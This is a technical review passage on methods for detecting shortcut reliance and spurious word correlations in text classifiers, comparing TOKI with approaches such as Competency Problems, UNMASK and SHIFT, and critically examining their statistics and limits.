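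| Set | Gain in accuracy over Naive | Gain in G-mean over Naive | Reduction in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 21% | 48% | 70% |
| CAMS | 43% | 35% | 68% |
| HateXplain | 46% | 28% | 81% |
| Software issues | 1% | 86% | 25% |
| TOKI's own set | 7% | 166% | 44% |

TOKI's accuracy on CAMS is about 143% *of* Naive's, so the 142% figure may come from confusing "142% of" with "142% higher than". It could also refer to the G-mean, where one gain is even larger. Both explanations are guesses. The misprinted G-mean for the software issues would add to the confusion, because it turns a gain of 86% into one of 161%.

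The mistake doesn't affect the main result, since TOKI clearly does better than Naive. Its 81% reduction in wrong verdicts on HateXplain is impressive if one accepts the labels. But someone who reads only the abstract would expect a result that no check could achieve on this benchmark, and wouldn't learn that a check that passes everything is more accurate than the baseline.

### Small samples and tuned thresholds

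Of these sets, the researchers labelled only TOKI's own to test how well it catches untrustworthy predictions. TOKI flagged 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions in that set, a specificity of 0.737, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.88. With sensitivity held at 0.938, that range gives a G-mean between 0.69 and 0.91. The share of correct flags is similarly uncertain, since 14 of 28 flags is compatible with anything from a third to two thirds.

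The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 19 predictions as independent. They come from six classifiers, and predictions by the same classifier may rely on the same shortcut. One classifier with an unusually obvious flaw could account for several of the catches.

Chance can't explain TOKI's advantage over Naive on this set, though. TOKI caught 14 of the 19 and Naive caught 2, so TOKI caught at least 12 that Naive missed.

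The software issues add another 45 predictions labelled untrustworthy based on people's judgments of the highlighted words. On the two sets together, TOKI caught 45 of 64 untrustworthy predictions, and about a third of its flags were right. On all five sets, it caught 849 of 1,154, and three quarters of its flags were right. The three-quarters figure largely reflects CAMS and HateXplain, which account for 774 of the 849 catches and whose labels come from overlap with marked passages. The one-third figure is a better guide to how often a person will agree with a flag, although it also depends on the share of untrustworthy predictions.

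Tuning is a smaller concern. Tung and colleagues chose TOKI's distance threshold on the same benchmark, but they used one value for all the classifiers, and a single number can't be fitted very closely to five sets. They also tuned Naive's threshold on the benchmark, so the comparison between the two systems is fairly even. The researchers could check the effect of tuning by choosing the distance threshold on four of the sets, scoring TOKI on the fifth, and repeating this for each set. This would be quick because they could reuse the explanations.

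They also designed most of the evaluation, choosing the datasets, the baseline, and the rules that turned older annotations into labels. Each choice may be reasonable, but someone with no stake in TOKI might have chosen differently. For example, a CAMS prediction counts as trustworthy if half of the highlighted words fall inside the marked passages, but nothing about the passages requires that cutoff. A cutoff of 40% would relabel some untrustworthy predictions as trustworthy, which would change TOKI's scores even though its verdicts stayed the same.

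Other researchers collected the human annotations for four of the five sets for other purposes, so those annotators had no reason to favour TOKI. This makes the benchmark less vulnerable to bias than TOWER's test set, which three of that paper's authors labelled.

### Independent tests

An outside team could settle several of these doubts by running TOKI on new labels, but no such test or replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) cites the TOKI paper but is about AI systems that do the work of software engineers. Lam Nguyen Tung, the TOKI paper's first author, is now especially interested in the related problem of testing whether AI coding tools are trustworthy and give explanations that meet software engineering standards. Research on that problem wouldn't replace a second test of TOKI.

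A proper test would be feasible. To estimate specificity to within about 0.1, a team would need around 75 untrustworthy predictions, assuming the true value is close to 0.74. In TOKI's own set, 19 of 245 usable predictions were untrustworthy, and at that rate the team would need about 970 usable predictions. Tung and colleagues could use only about a quarter of the predictions they sampled, so the team would have to start with almost 4,000. If three people each spent 22 seconds on every prediction, the reading would take about 24 hours per person.

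An easier first step would be to add TOWER's test set to the benchmark, which would more than double the number of untrustworthy predictions labelled directly for trustworthiness, from 19 to 40. However, TOWER's verdicts determined which predictions were included in that test set, so the share of correct flags might differ on ordinary data.

*UNMASK* (2026) presents a different approach to automating the search for shortcuts. A language model proposes patterns that a program can mark as present or absent in any text. For the newsgroup classifier, one might be "the text contains the word 'Posting'". The pipeline tests the proposed patterns statistically, then removes the matching features from texts to see whether the classifier's predictions change. It keeps the patterns whose removal has an effect and uses them to reduce the classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

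The pipeline tests the classifier directly by removing features, so unlike TOKI it doesn't depend on a list of importance scores. It also examines a whole pattern at once, while TOKI judges one prediction at a time and may flag some predictions that rely on "Posting" but pass others. However, the pipeline can find only the patterns that the language model suggests, and removing a feature shows that the classifier uses it without showing that this is a mistake. For example, removing "terrible" would also affect a classifier that reasonably relies on that word to identify negative reviews.

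*UNMASK* reports that the last stage did as well on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, as an existing method that needs hand-labelled groups. The pipeline had no labels for the demographic groups that the comments mention. This is evidence that a program can find and correct some shortcuts without a human reader, but not that TOKI's verdicts are right, because the comparison was with a debiasing method rather than with a person's judgment of a word list.

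### Dividing the work with human reviewers

TOKI's results support using it to decide which predictions a person should read first. On every set, flagged predictions were much more likely to be untrustworthy than passed ones. The difference was largest for the software issues, where 28% of flagged predictions were untrustworthy, compared with 0.7% of passed ones. The labels are imperfect, but their errors would have to be very lopsided to create a gap that large.

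The evidence doesn't support replacing human readers entirely with TOKI. A developer who discarded every flagged prediction in TOKI's own set would discard as many good predictions as bad ones. On the software issues, she would discard more than two good predictions for every bad one.

A developer also can't ignore the predictions that passed, because 13% of them were untrustworthy on CAMS. A smaller share is harder to notice. On TOKI's own set, 5 of the 217 predictions that passed were untrustworthy. A random sample of 50 would contain none of the five about 27% of the time, so a developer who found nothing wrong in such a sample would learn fairly little.

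Missing a quarter of the untrustworthy predictions might matter little if the aim is to discover shortcuts, because a shortcut usually affects many predictions and a developer needs to see it only a few times. If TOKI missed each prediction independently with probability 0.26, then given three predictions with the same shortcut, it would miss all three less than 2% of the time.

But the misses aren't independent, because TOKI uses the same keyword list for every prediction of a class. If the name "Matthew" is a keyword for "Christianity", the developer may never see a flag for that shortcut. The average specificity could be the same whether a check catches three quarters of the cases of every shortcut, or every case of most shortcuts and none of the rest. The second would be much worse for a developer, who would fix the flagged shortcuts and could easily believe that the classifier had no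 others.

Besides deciding whether to agree with a flag, a reviewer has to consider why the classifier relied on those words. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) examines words that strongly influence a classifier but make little sense to people as evidence. "Chicago" isn't related to deception, so TOKI would probably flag a prediction that relied on it, and most annotators would probably call the prediction untrustworthy. Yet the word may reflect a real habit of people who write fake reviews. Someone who has never stayed at a hotel might mention the city more often because they can't describe the room.

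The paper uses a language model to suggest such habits as hypotheses, then tests whether each one helps to distinguish genuine from deceptive reviews and whether it still does so in other data. A person who rejected "Chicago" at a glance would agree with TOKI, and both could be wrong for the same reason. She would need reviews from other cities, or at least from another source, to find out.

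## Whether a class-related word is always a legitimate reason

"Chicago" is unrelated to deception, but it may be fair evidence that a review is fake. A word can also be closely related to the predicted class and still be a bad reason for predicting it. TOWER and TOKI test only relatedness, so they treat every class-related word as a good reason and every unrelated word as a bad one.

### Four hard cases

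Classifiers that look for abusive comments often learn to rely on the names of religious and ethnic groups. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, point out that these names may correlate with the toxic class because people often harass the groups, although the names themselves are not toxic. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a comment "hate speech" almost entirely because it contains "Muslim". Texts about hate speech often name the groups it targets, so an embedding may place "Muslim" fairly close to the class name, and a relatedness check would then pass the prediction. The same classifier might also wrongly label an announcement of a mosque's open day "hate speech". Neither TOWER nor TOKI would examine that prediction, because they check only correct ones.

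A word can be a legitimate reason for a prediction without being related to the predicted class. A classifier should rely on "not" when it labels "The film was not good" as negative, but a relatedness check may flag that prediction because "not" has no particular connection with the class "negative".

In a sarcastic review, a word related to one class can be evidence for the opposite class. "Excellent, another three-hour film about accountants" is a complaint, and a classifier that detected the sarcasm would use "excellent" as part of its reason for the label "negative". A check that treats "excellent" as praise would flag this. A cruder classifier that labels every review containing "excellent" as positive would usually be right, and the check would pass all of those predictions.

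A classifier that sorts clinical notes by diagnosis might predict "cancer" whenever a note mentions the Lakeside Cancer Centre (an invented hospital). The hospital's name contains the name of the class, and it is real evidence, since doctors mostly send patients there because they suspect cancer. Relying on the name may be good enough for sorting the hospital's own archive. But a classifier meant to find diagnoses that doctors have missed would only repeat the referring doctor's suspicion, and it would lose its main clue at any other hospital.

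### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise.

Their argument starts from the fact that context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" can occur after a negation, in a metaphor or in a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader would not label a review from this word alone. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore not let a program succeed by looking at single words. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common classes, this means

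p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where xᵢ might be the presence of "amazing". Any word that departs from 0.5 is an artifact of how people wrote or collected the texts.

They model the collection process as a person who draws texts from an unbiased source and sometimes discards one. Suppose 200 texts contain "amazing", half of them positive, and the person discards half of the negative ones. Then 100 positive and 50 negative texts remain, so 2/3 of them are positive. In general, if the person discards a negative text containing the word with probability r, the share of positive texts is 1/(2 − r).

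More data collected in the same way doesn't help. With r = 0.1, the expected share is 0.526. To test whether an observed share p̂ among n texts differs from 0.5, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

This gives 0.5 for 100 texts, which could easily be chance, and 5.3 for 10,000 texts, which is significant even after correcting for tests on tens of thousands of words. The bias is the same in both cases, but it is detectable in the larger dataset, and a classifier can learn it.

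The researchers applied a three-class version of the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Many of the 28,000 words in the vocabulary failed, including "for", "to" and "near". They then gave a trained model single words as input. The model assigned a class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly tied to that class than for the words least tied to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

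Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" makes praise more likely in real film reviews, and that using it helps if the goal is to classify such reviews accurately. They object to treating that accuracy as evidence that a machine understands how people express sentiment. If their standard also applied to ordinary classifiers, no single word would ever be a legitimate reason. The third premise behind TOWER and TOKI would then always fail, and the only sensible check would flag every prediction that rested on one word.

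The argument is about what a dataset can test, so most developers who want to sort reviews can accept it and still treat "amazing" as a legitimate reason. The argument does give them grounds to worry about sarcasm and negation, where relying on the word fails. It doesn't help them decide whether "Posting" is legitimate, because the statistical test doesn't distinguish "Posting" from "amazing".

Removing all such correlations from a dataset also removes useful information. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal. If someone deleted reviews until "amazing" was equally common in praise and complaints, it would be harder for a classifier to learn that the word usually expresses praise.

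### Pizza and "amazing"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations differ. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, but it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also keeps the sentiment positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative.

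He makes this precise with a small artificial language. Each review is about pizza or sushi and is positive or negative. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. When α = 0.6, this is 0.8, so "pizza" is quite a good clue. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change its sentiment, which depends only on the rest of the sentence. In a town where the sushi is better than the pizza, α could be negative, and a classifier that relied on "pizza" as a positive clue would do worse than guessing.

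The opposite can happen as well. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of these four sentences:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| It was great | Positive |
| It was not great | Negative |
| It was disappointing | Negative |
| It was not disappointing | Positive |

Half of the sentences containing "great" are positive, and so are half of those containing "not". No single word is informative about the label, so the dataset is a competency problem. Yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the label.

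A word's correlation with a class is therefore a poor guide to whether the label depends on the word. Eisenstein concludes that someone has to supply knowledge of the task. For example, a person who knows that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in the film can swap the actors' names and see whether the prediction changes. Word embeddings don't contain this rule.

His analysis also doesn't distinguish "not" from "great", since the label depends on both. Anyone who wants a classifier to treat "great" as a better reason than "not" needs a further argument.

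### Necessary and sufficient words

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) reply more directly to Gardner and colleagues. They argue that a classifier should depend on the word "not", but that depending on it alone is a mistake. Their framework gives each feature two numbers.

- **Probability of necessity:** among texts that have the feature and the label, how often the right label would change if something else replaced the feature.
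- **Probability of sufficiency:** among texts that have neither the feature nor the label, how often adding the feature would produce the label.

Suppose someone replaces "not" with another word that fits in 100 negative reviews. If 60 are no longer negative, the probability of necessity is 0.6. If adding "not" to 100 positive reviews makes 30 of them negative, the probability of sufficiency is 0.3. The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, which is 0.7 here.

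A director's name such as "Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with other words. The table shows rough judgments, not measurements, on the same questions for some of the words discussed so far.

| Word and predicted class | Related to the class? | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
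|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting", atheism | No | No | No |
| "Not", negative | No | Often | Rarely |
| "Muslim", hate speech | Possibly | Sometimes | No |
| "Excellent", positive | Yes | In short reviews | In short reviews |

The relatedness column matches neither of the other two columns. A relatedness check gives the same result for "not" and "Posting", although removing "not" changes what the review means and removing "Posting" does not.

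The probability of necessity for "Muslim" depends on which replacements a person or program chooses. Some hateful comments would become harmless if "mosquitoes" replaced "Muslims", because they would no longer attack a group of people, but they would stay hateful if the name of another group replaced it.

The framework handles the word "excellent" poorly. Deleting it from a long, enthusiastic review wouldn't change the right label, because plenty of other praise would remain, and adding it to a long complaint wouldn't make the complaint positive. By these measures, "excellent" would look as irrelevant as "Spielberg", much as word omission gave both "dull" and "boring" a score of zero. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that context can modify any feature's effect and that a strict reading of their definition makes all features spurious. They also note that estimating the measures takes a lot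 of work, because a person has to read the altered texts.

Their experiments on MNLI, another set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, show why the distinction matters. They planted "!!" as an irrelevant feature, mostly in neutral pairs. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. Overlap usually matters because changing a shared word tends to change the label. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The actor paid the guard".

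Erasing information about "!!" from a model's internal representation hardly changed its accuracy, but erasing information about overlap made accuracy drop sharply on the hardest pairs. Balancing the training data also had different effects for the two features. Models trained only on pairs with "!!" or only on pairs without it did about equally well on the other kind. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap and label were unrelated in their training data.

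A developer who removes every word that TOKI flags would therefore improve the newsgroup classifier but damage the sentiment classifier, since both flags would look the same to her.

### Words labelled by people

Wang and Culotta ask people to decide which of a few hundred words are legitimate, then train a program to imitate those decisions for other words. They call a word's correlation with a class genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. Two annotators applying this rule agreed on 96% of the words.

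The program can't rely on how strongly a word goes with a class. In their film review classifier, the name of the action star Steven Seagal had more weight than "failure". Instead, the program looks for natural comparisons. For each sentence containing a word, it finds another sentence in which a different word appears in a very similar context, then checks whether the labels differ. With labels of 1 and −1, the average effect of a word w is

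τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence with w − label of its match).

One positive sentence includes "it's refreshing to see a movie that". Its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative sentence, so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A sentence that praises direction by Spielberg matches one that praises direction by someone called Kevin. Both are positive, so the pair adds 0 for "spielberg".

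The example with "refreshing" also shows a problem with comparing only the five words on each side. Nothing in "it's rare to see a movie that" is negative, so the negative label probably comes from the rest of the sentence, which the program doesn't compare. Wang and Culotta know that matches vary in quality and give the program further measurements, such as how similar the two contexts are.

With 200 to 300 labelled words, the program's area under the ROC curve was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the dataset. Guessing would score 0.5, so the program still makes many mistakes. It worked nearly as well on a new kind of text, so a developer may be able to reuse labels from another project. Removing the words it rated most likely to be spurious could also make classifiers more accurate on their hardest cases, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg.

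The method can catch group names in toxicity detection because an annotator can mark them as spurious. It is less suited to "not", which is a good reason in some sentences and a bad one in others, but gets only one label.

### Words that matter in only one dataset

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares datasets instead of labelling words. "Great" should matter to a sentiment classifier whether it reads about films or restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. The researchers run one classifier on two datasets and score each word's importance in both, using attention scores, the weights a BERT model gives to words when it combines them. Words whose importance drops most from one dataset to the other are candidate shortcuts.

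This comparison also picks out "delicious", which is important for restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews, but is a good reason for a positive label. The researchers therefore add a test that replaces each candidate with close synonyms. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty" should hardly change accuracy if the word is a genuine reason, but may change the prediction if it is a shortcut. In one product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

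Examples from Tung and colleagues suggest that this test can err in both directions. One prediction stayed the same after ten replacements, although it seemed to rely on words like "through", while a sensible prediction changed when "humorous" replaced "entertaining".

People may also disagree about the results. Wang and colleagues' list of shortcuts for film reviews, which human annotators verified, includes "recycled", although a critic who calls a plot recycled is usually complaining about it.

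The need for a suitable second dataset is a more serious limit. *UNMASK* objects that the method assumes at least one dataset lacks the shortcut, which is rarely true if the same annotation practices produced both. Group names are a likely example. If people harass the same groups on two websites, the names will matter in both datasets and look as genuine as "great" does for sentiment. For the hospital classifier, though, a second hospital's notes would be ideal.

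### Patterns written as executable tests

Ravuru and Srivastava built *UNMASK* to find shortcuts without hand-labelled words or a second dataset. The pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 training texts without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such line tests whether the second sentence of a pair contains "no", "never" or another word from a list of negations.
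2. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and a program merges duplicates.
3. The program tests whether each pattern goes with a class, using one part of the data to find the association and another part to confirm it. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. It looks at texts that have the pattern but belong to a different class. If the classifier predicts the associated class unusually often there, the pattern moves on to the last test.
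5. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the right label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the old label.

The pipeline confirms a pattern if the average drop in the classifier's probability for the associated class is more than 3 points and statistically significant. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, 172 remained after the checks on code and duplicates, and ten reached the later stages. Proposing the patterns and generating the edits cost about $10 in language model fees.

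The classifiers were built on BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model. The pipeline confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows some of them. An odds ratio above 1 means the pattern makes the class more likely. Negation words have an odds ratio of 2.86 because 53% of the pairs with the pattern were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the pairs without it.

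| Pattern | Associated class | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | BERT |
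| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the bottom row as a sign that a classifier may ignore a pattern with a high odds ratio. This is possible, but the test had only 27 edited pairs. They calculated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured, so the result is weak evidence either way.

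Joshi and colleagues would call negation and overlap necessary patterns, but the edits show why they can still count as shortcuts. In one example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown", so the sentence still contains a negation but no word from the pattern's list. A fall in probability shows that the classifier reacts to how the sentence expresses the negation, which shouldn't matter when the right label is the same. This is a better test than deleting "not", which would change the meaning.

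The confirmed patterns also appear to have harmed the BERT classifier. Its accuracy was 52.4% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat rules based on word overlap, and rose to 65.0% after training that reduced its reliance on the patterns.

### Group names and insults

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, six of the ten patterns that *UNMASK* selected contained words for religious, racial or other identity groups. They covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". A seventh pattern was about racism and sexism in general. The pipeline confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups reduced BERT's probability for "toxic" by about 52 points.

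A relatedness check could easily miss this shortcut, and a search based on correlation alone can miss it too. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by how strongly they correlated with a class, the top ten were all insults, and none were group names.

The edits usually removed several patterns from a comment at once, so the 52 points are an upper limit on the effect of the names alone. A stricter test removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns passed this test on BERT, including all those with group names, so accompanying insults are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

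But the largest fall, about 67 points, came from removing words like "idiot" and "stupid". These words are good reasons to call a comment toxic, and a relatedness check should accept them. The pipeline groups them with "Muslim" because no later stage tests GPT-4o's judgment that a pattern shouldn't matter. That judgment was wrong, or at least too sweeping. The classifier may still rely on these words too much, since it is far less confident about attacks without them, but some drop in confidence is reasonable because an attack without the insult is often milder.

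Reducing a classifier's reliance on group names can also make it less accurate on toxic comments. With one training method, the classifier that used the pipeline's patterns was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups, but less accurate on toxic ones, than classifiers that used simpler pattern searches. This fits the earlier point that a group's name is sometimes part of what makes a comment hateful.

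### Sentiment words that the test did not confirm

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on two film review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. It selected ten patterns for each, nearly all lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "terrible". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns appeared in enough reviews to be tested, and the pipeline confirmed none of them. The average change in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

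The researchers say they expected the check not to confirm the sentiment words, because those words are what the task measures. By that reasoning, it should not have confirmed the insults either, since they are a large part of what toxicity detection measures. In an appendix, the researchers suggest instead that the classifiers had learned to ignore the sentiment words. That is hard to believe of a classifier that gets 92% of IMDB reviews right. When the researchers used a method to erase the patterns from the classifier's internal representation, its accuracy fell to 72%.

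A simpler explanation is that the edited reviews still contained plenty of sentiment. Suppose a review calls a film "terrible". The edit must remove that word without using a plain synonym, but it must also keep the review negative, so some criticism has to remain. GPT-4o might write that the film "fails at everything it tries". IMDB reviews also average 231 words, so most will contain other complaints that the edit doesn't touch.

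The result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores "terrible", and it doesn't establish that the word is a legitimate reason. It does suggest that the prediction holds when other criticism is present. This is encouraging, because a classifier that uses "terrible" for its meaning should ideally give the same probability. A classifier that reacted to the spelling of one word would probably do worse on the edited reviews.

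A fairer test would compare three versions of each review: one with the sentiment words deleted, one with neutral words in their place, and one that expresses the same opinion in different words. If the probability fell for the first two versions but not for the third, the classifier would be using the opinion and not just the words. Ravuru and Srivastava tested only the third version, and they trained one BERT classifier once on each dataset.

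The pipeline also can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a simple test, such as a topic or a writing style. An edit that removes a pattern may also change something else in the text. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the right label, so a few of the measured falls may be reasonable responses to a changed meaning.

### Removing features inside the model

A shortcut may be spread over many words. A classifier that guesses people's jobs from their biographies may use "she", "her" and women's first names, which all indicate gender. A relatedness check might accept "she" as a reason for "nurse", because the two words often appear together in the texts used to train the embeddings.

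*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, presents a method called SHIFT for such cases. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of them respond to something a person can recognise. In the experiment with biographies, some influential features responded to terms from medicine or academia, and others to "he" or female names.

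A person looks at the features that most influence the classifier and decides which are unrelated to the task. The program then sets those features to zero so the classifier can't use them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of such methods, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of features to remove.

SHIFT can work even when the training data contain no counterexamples. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a worst case in which gender perfectly predicts profession in the training data. If every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, no statistic computed from those data can show whether the classifier should learn gender or profession, but a person who reads the features can tell immediately.

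Automating the person's part would take less work. *Decoding Dark Matter* does this by removing the features that contribute most to predicting gender on a balanced set of biographies, and it chooses how many to remove based on how well the classifier then predicts profession. This method needs data in which gender and profession are unrelated, and a developer with enough such data could train on it directly.

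*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT for another purpose, to measure the quality of sparse autoencoders. Its score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are gone, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier without the bias. If these are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is 0.67, so removing the features has closed two thirds of the gap.

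A language model could also read the texts that activate a feature and judge whether the feature is relevant. Someone should first compare the model's judgments with people's, because GPT-4o proposed "superb" as an irrelevant pattern in film reviews. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which uses SHIFT as a baseline for a newer method, still picks out the gender features by hand.

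Finding a shortcut in a model's internal activity doesn't prove that the shortcut does harm. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and trained simple classifiers to read both the sentiment and the shortcut from the model's activity. Singh proposes that a shortcut is harmful when the two readings depend on similar directions in that activity. The results only partly fit this proposal. Labels like "Speaker 1:" had a direction almost at right angles to sentiment, yet on one model they caused a gap of about 30 points between accuracy with and without the shortcut, twice the gap for word overlap. The four improvements reported for the proposed remedy are all exactly 10.0 points, which is odd enough that another team should repeat the experiment. The method requires someone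 to name the shortcut in advance, so it couldn't replace TOKI.

### What each method needs

The methods require different things of a developer, and they catch different mistakes.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can catch that a relatedness check may miss | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Culotta | 200 to 300 words labelled by people | Group names in toxicity detection | Words like "not", whose role depends on context |
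| Wang and colleagues | A second dataset for the same task | The name of a local hospital | Shortcuts that both datasets share |
| *UNMASK* | Access to language models | Word overlap, text length and group names | Good reasons such as insults |
| SHIFT | Access to the model's internal activity, a sparse autoencoder and a person to read its features | Gender, spread over many words | Features that nobody can interpret |

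Of these, TOKI needs only the training data and the class names. A developer could also use one of these methods to remove suspicious words from TOKI's keyword lists. If "Muslim" were no longer a keyword for "hate speech", TOKI would flag predictions that rely mainly on that word.

Whichever method is used, someone still has to decide what the task is. For the cancer classifier, annotators would probably mark "Lakeside" as spurious, and testing the classifier on a note with the name removed would show whether it uses the name. But whether using the name is a mistake depends on what the hospital wants the classifier for. If the hospital wants to use it elsewhere, the developer can remove the name from the training notes, retrain the classifier and compare the two versions on another hospital's patients.
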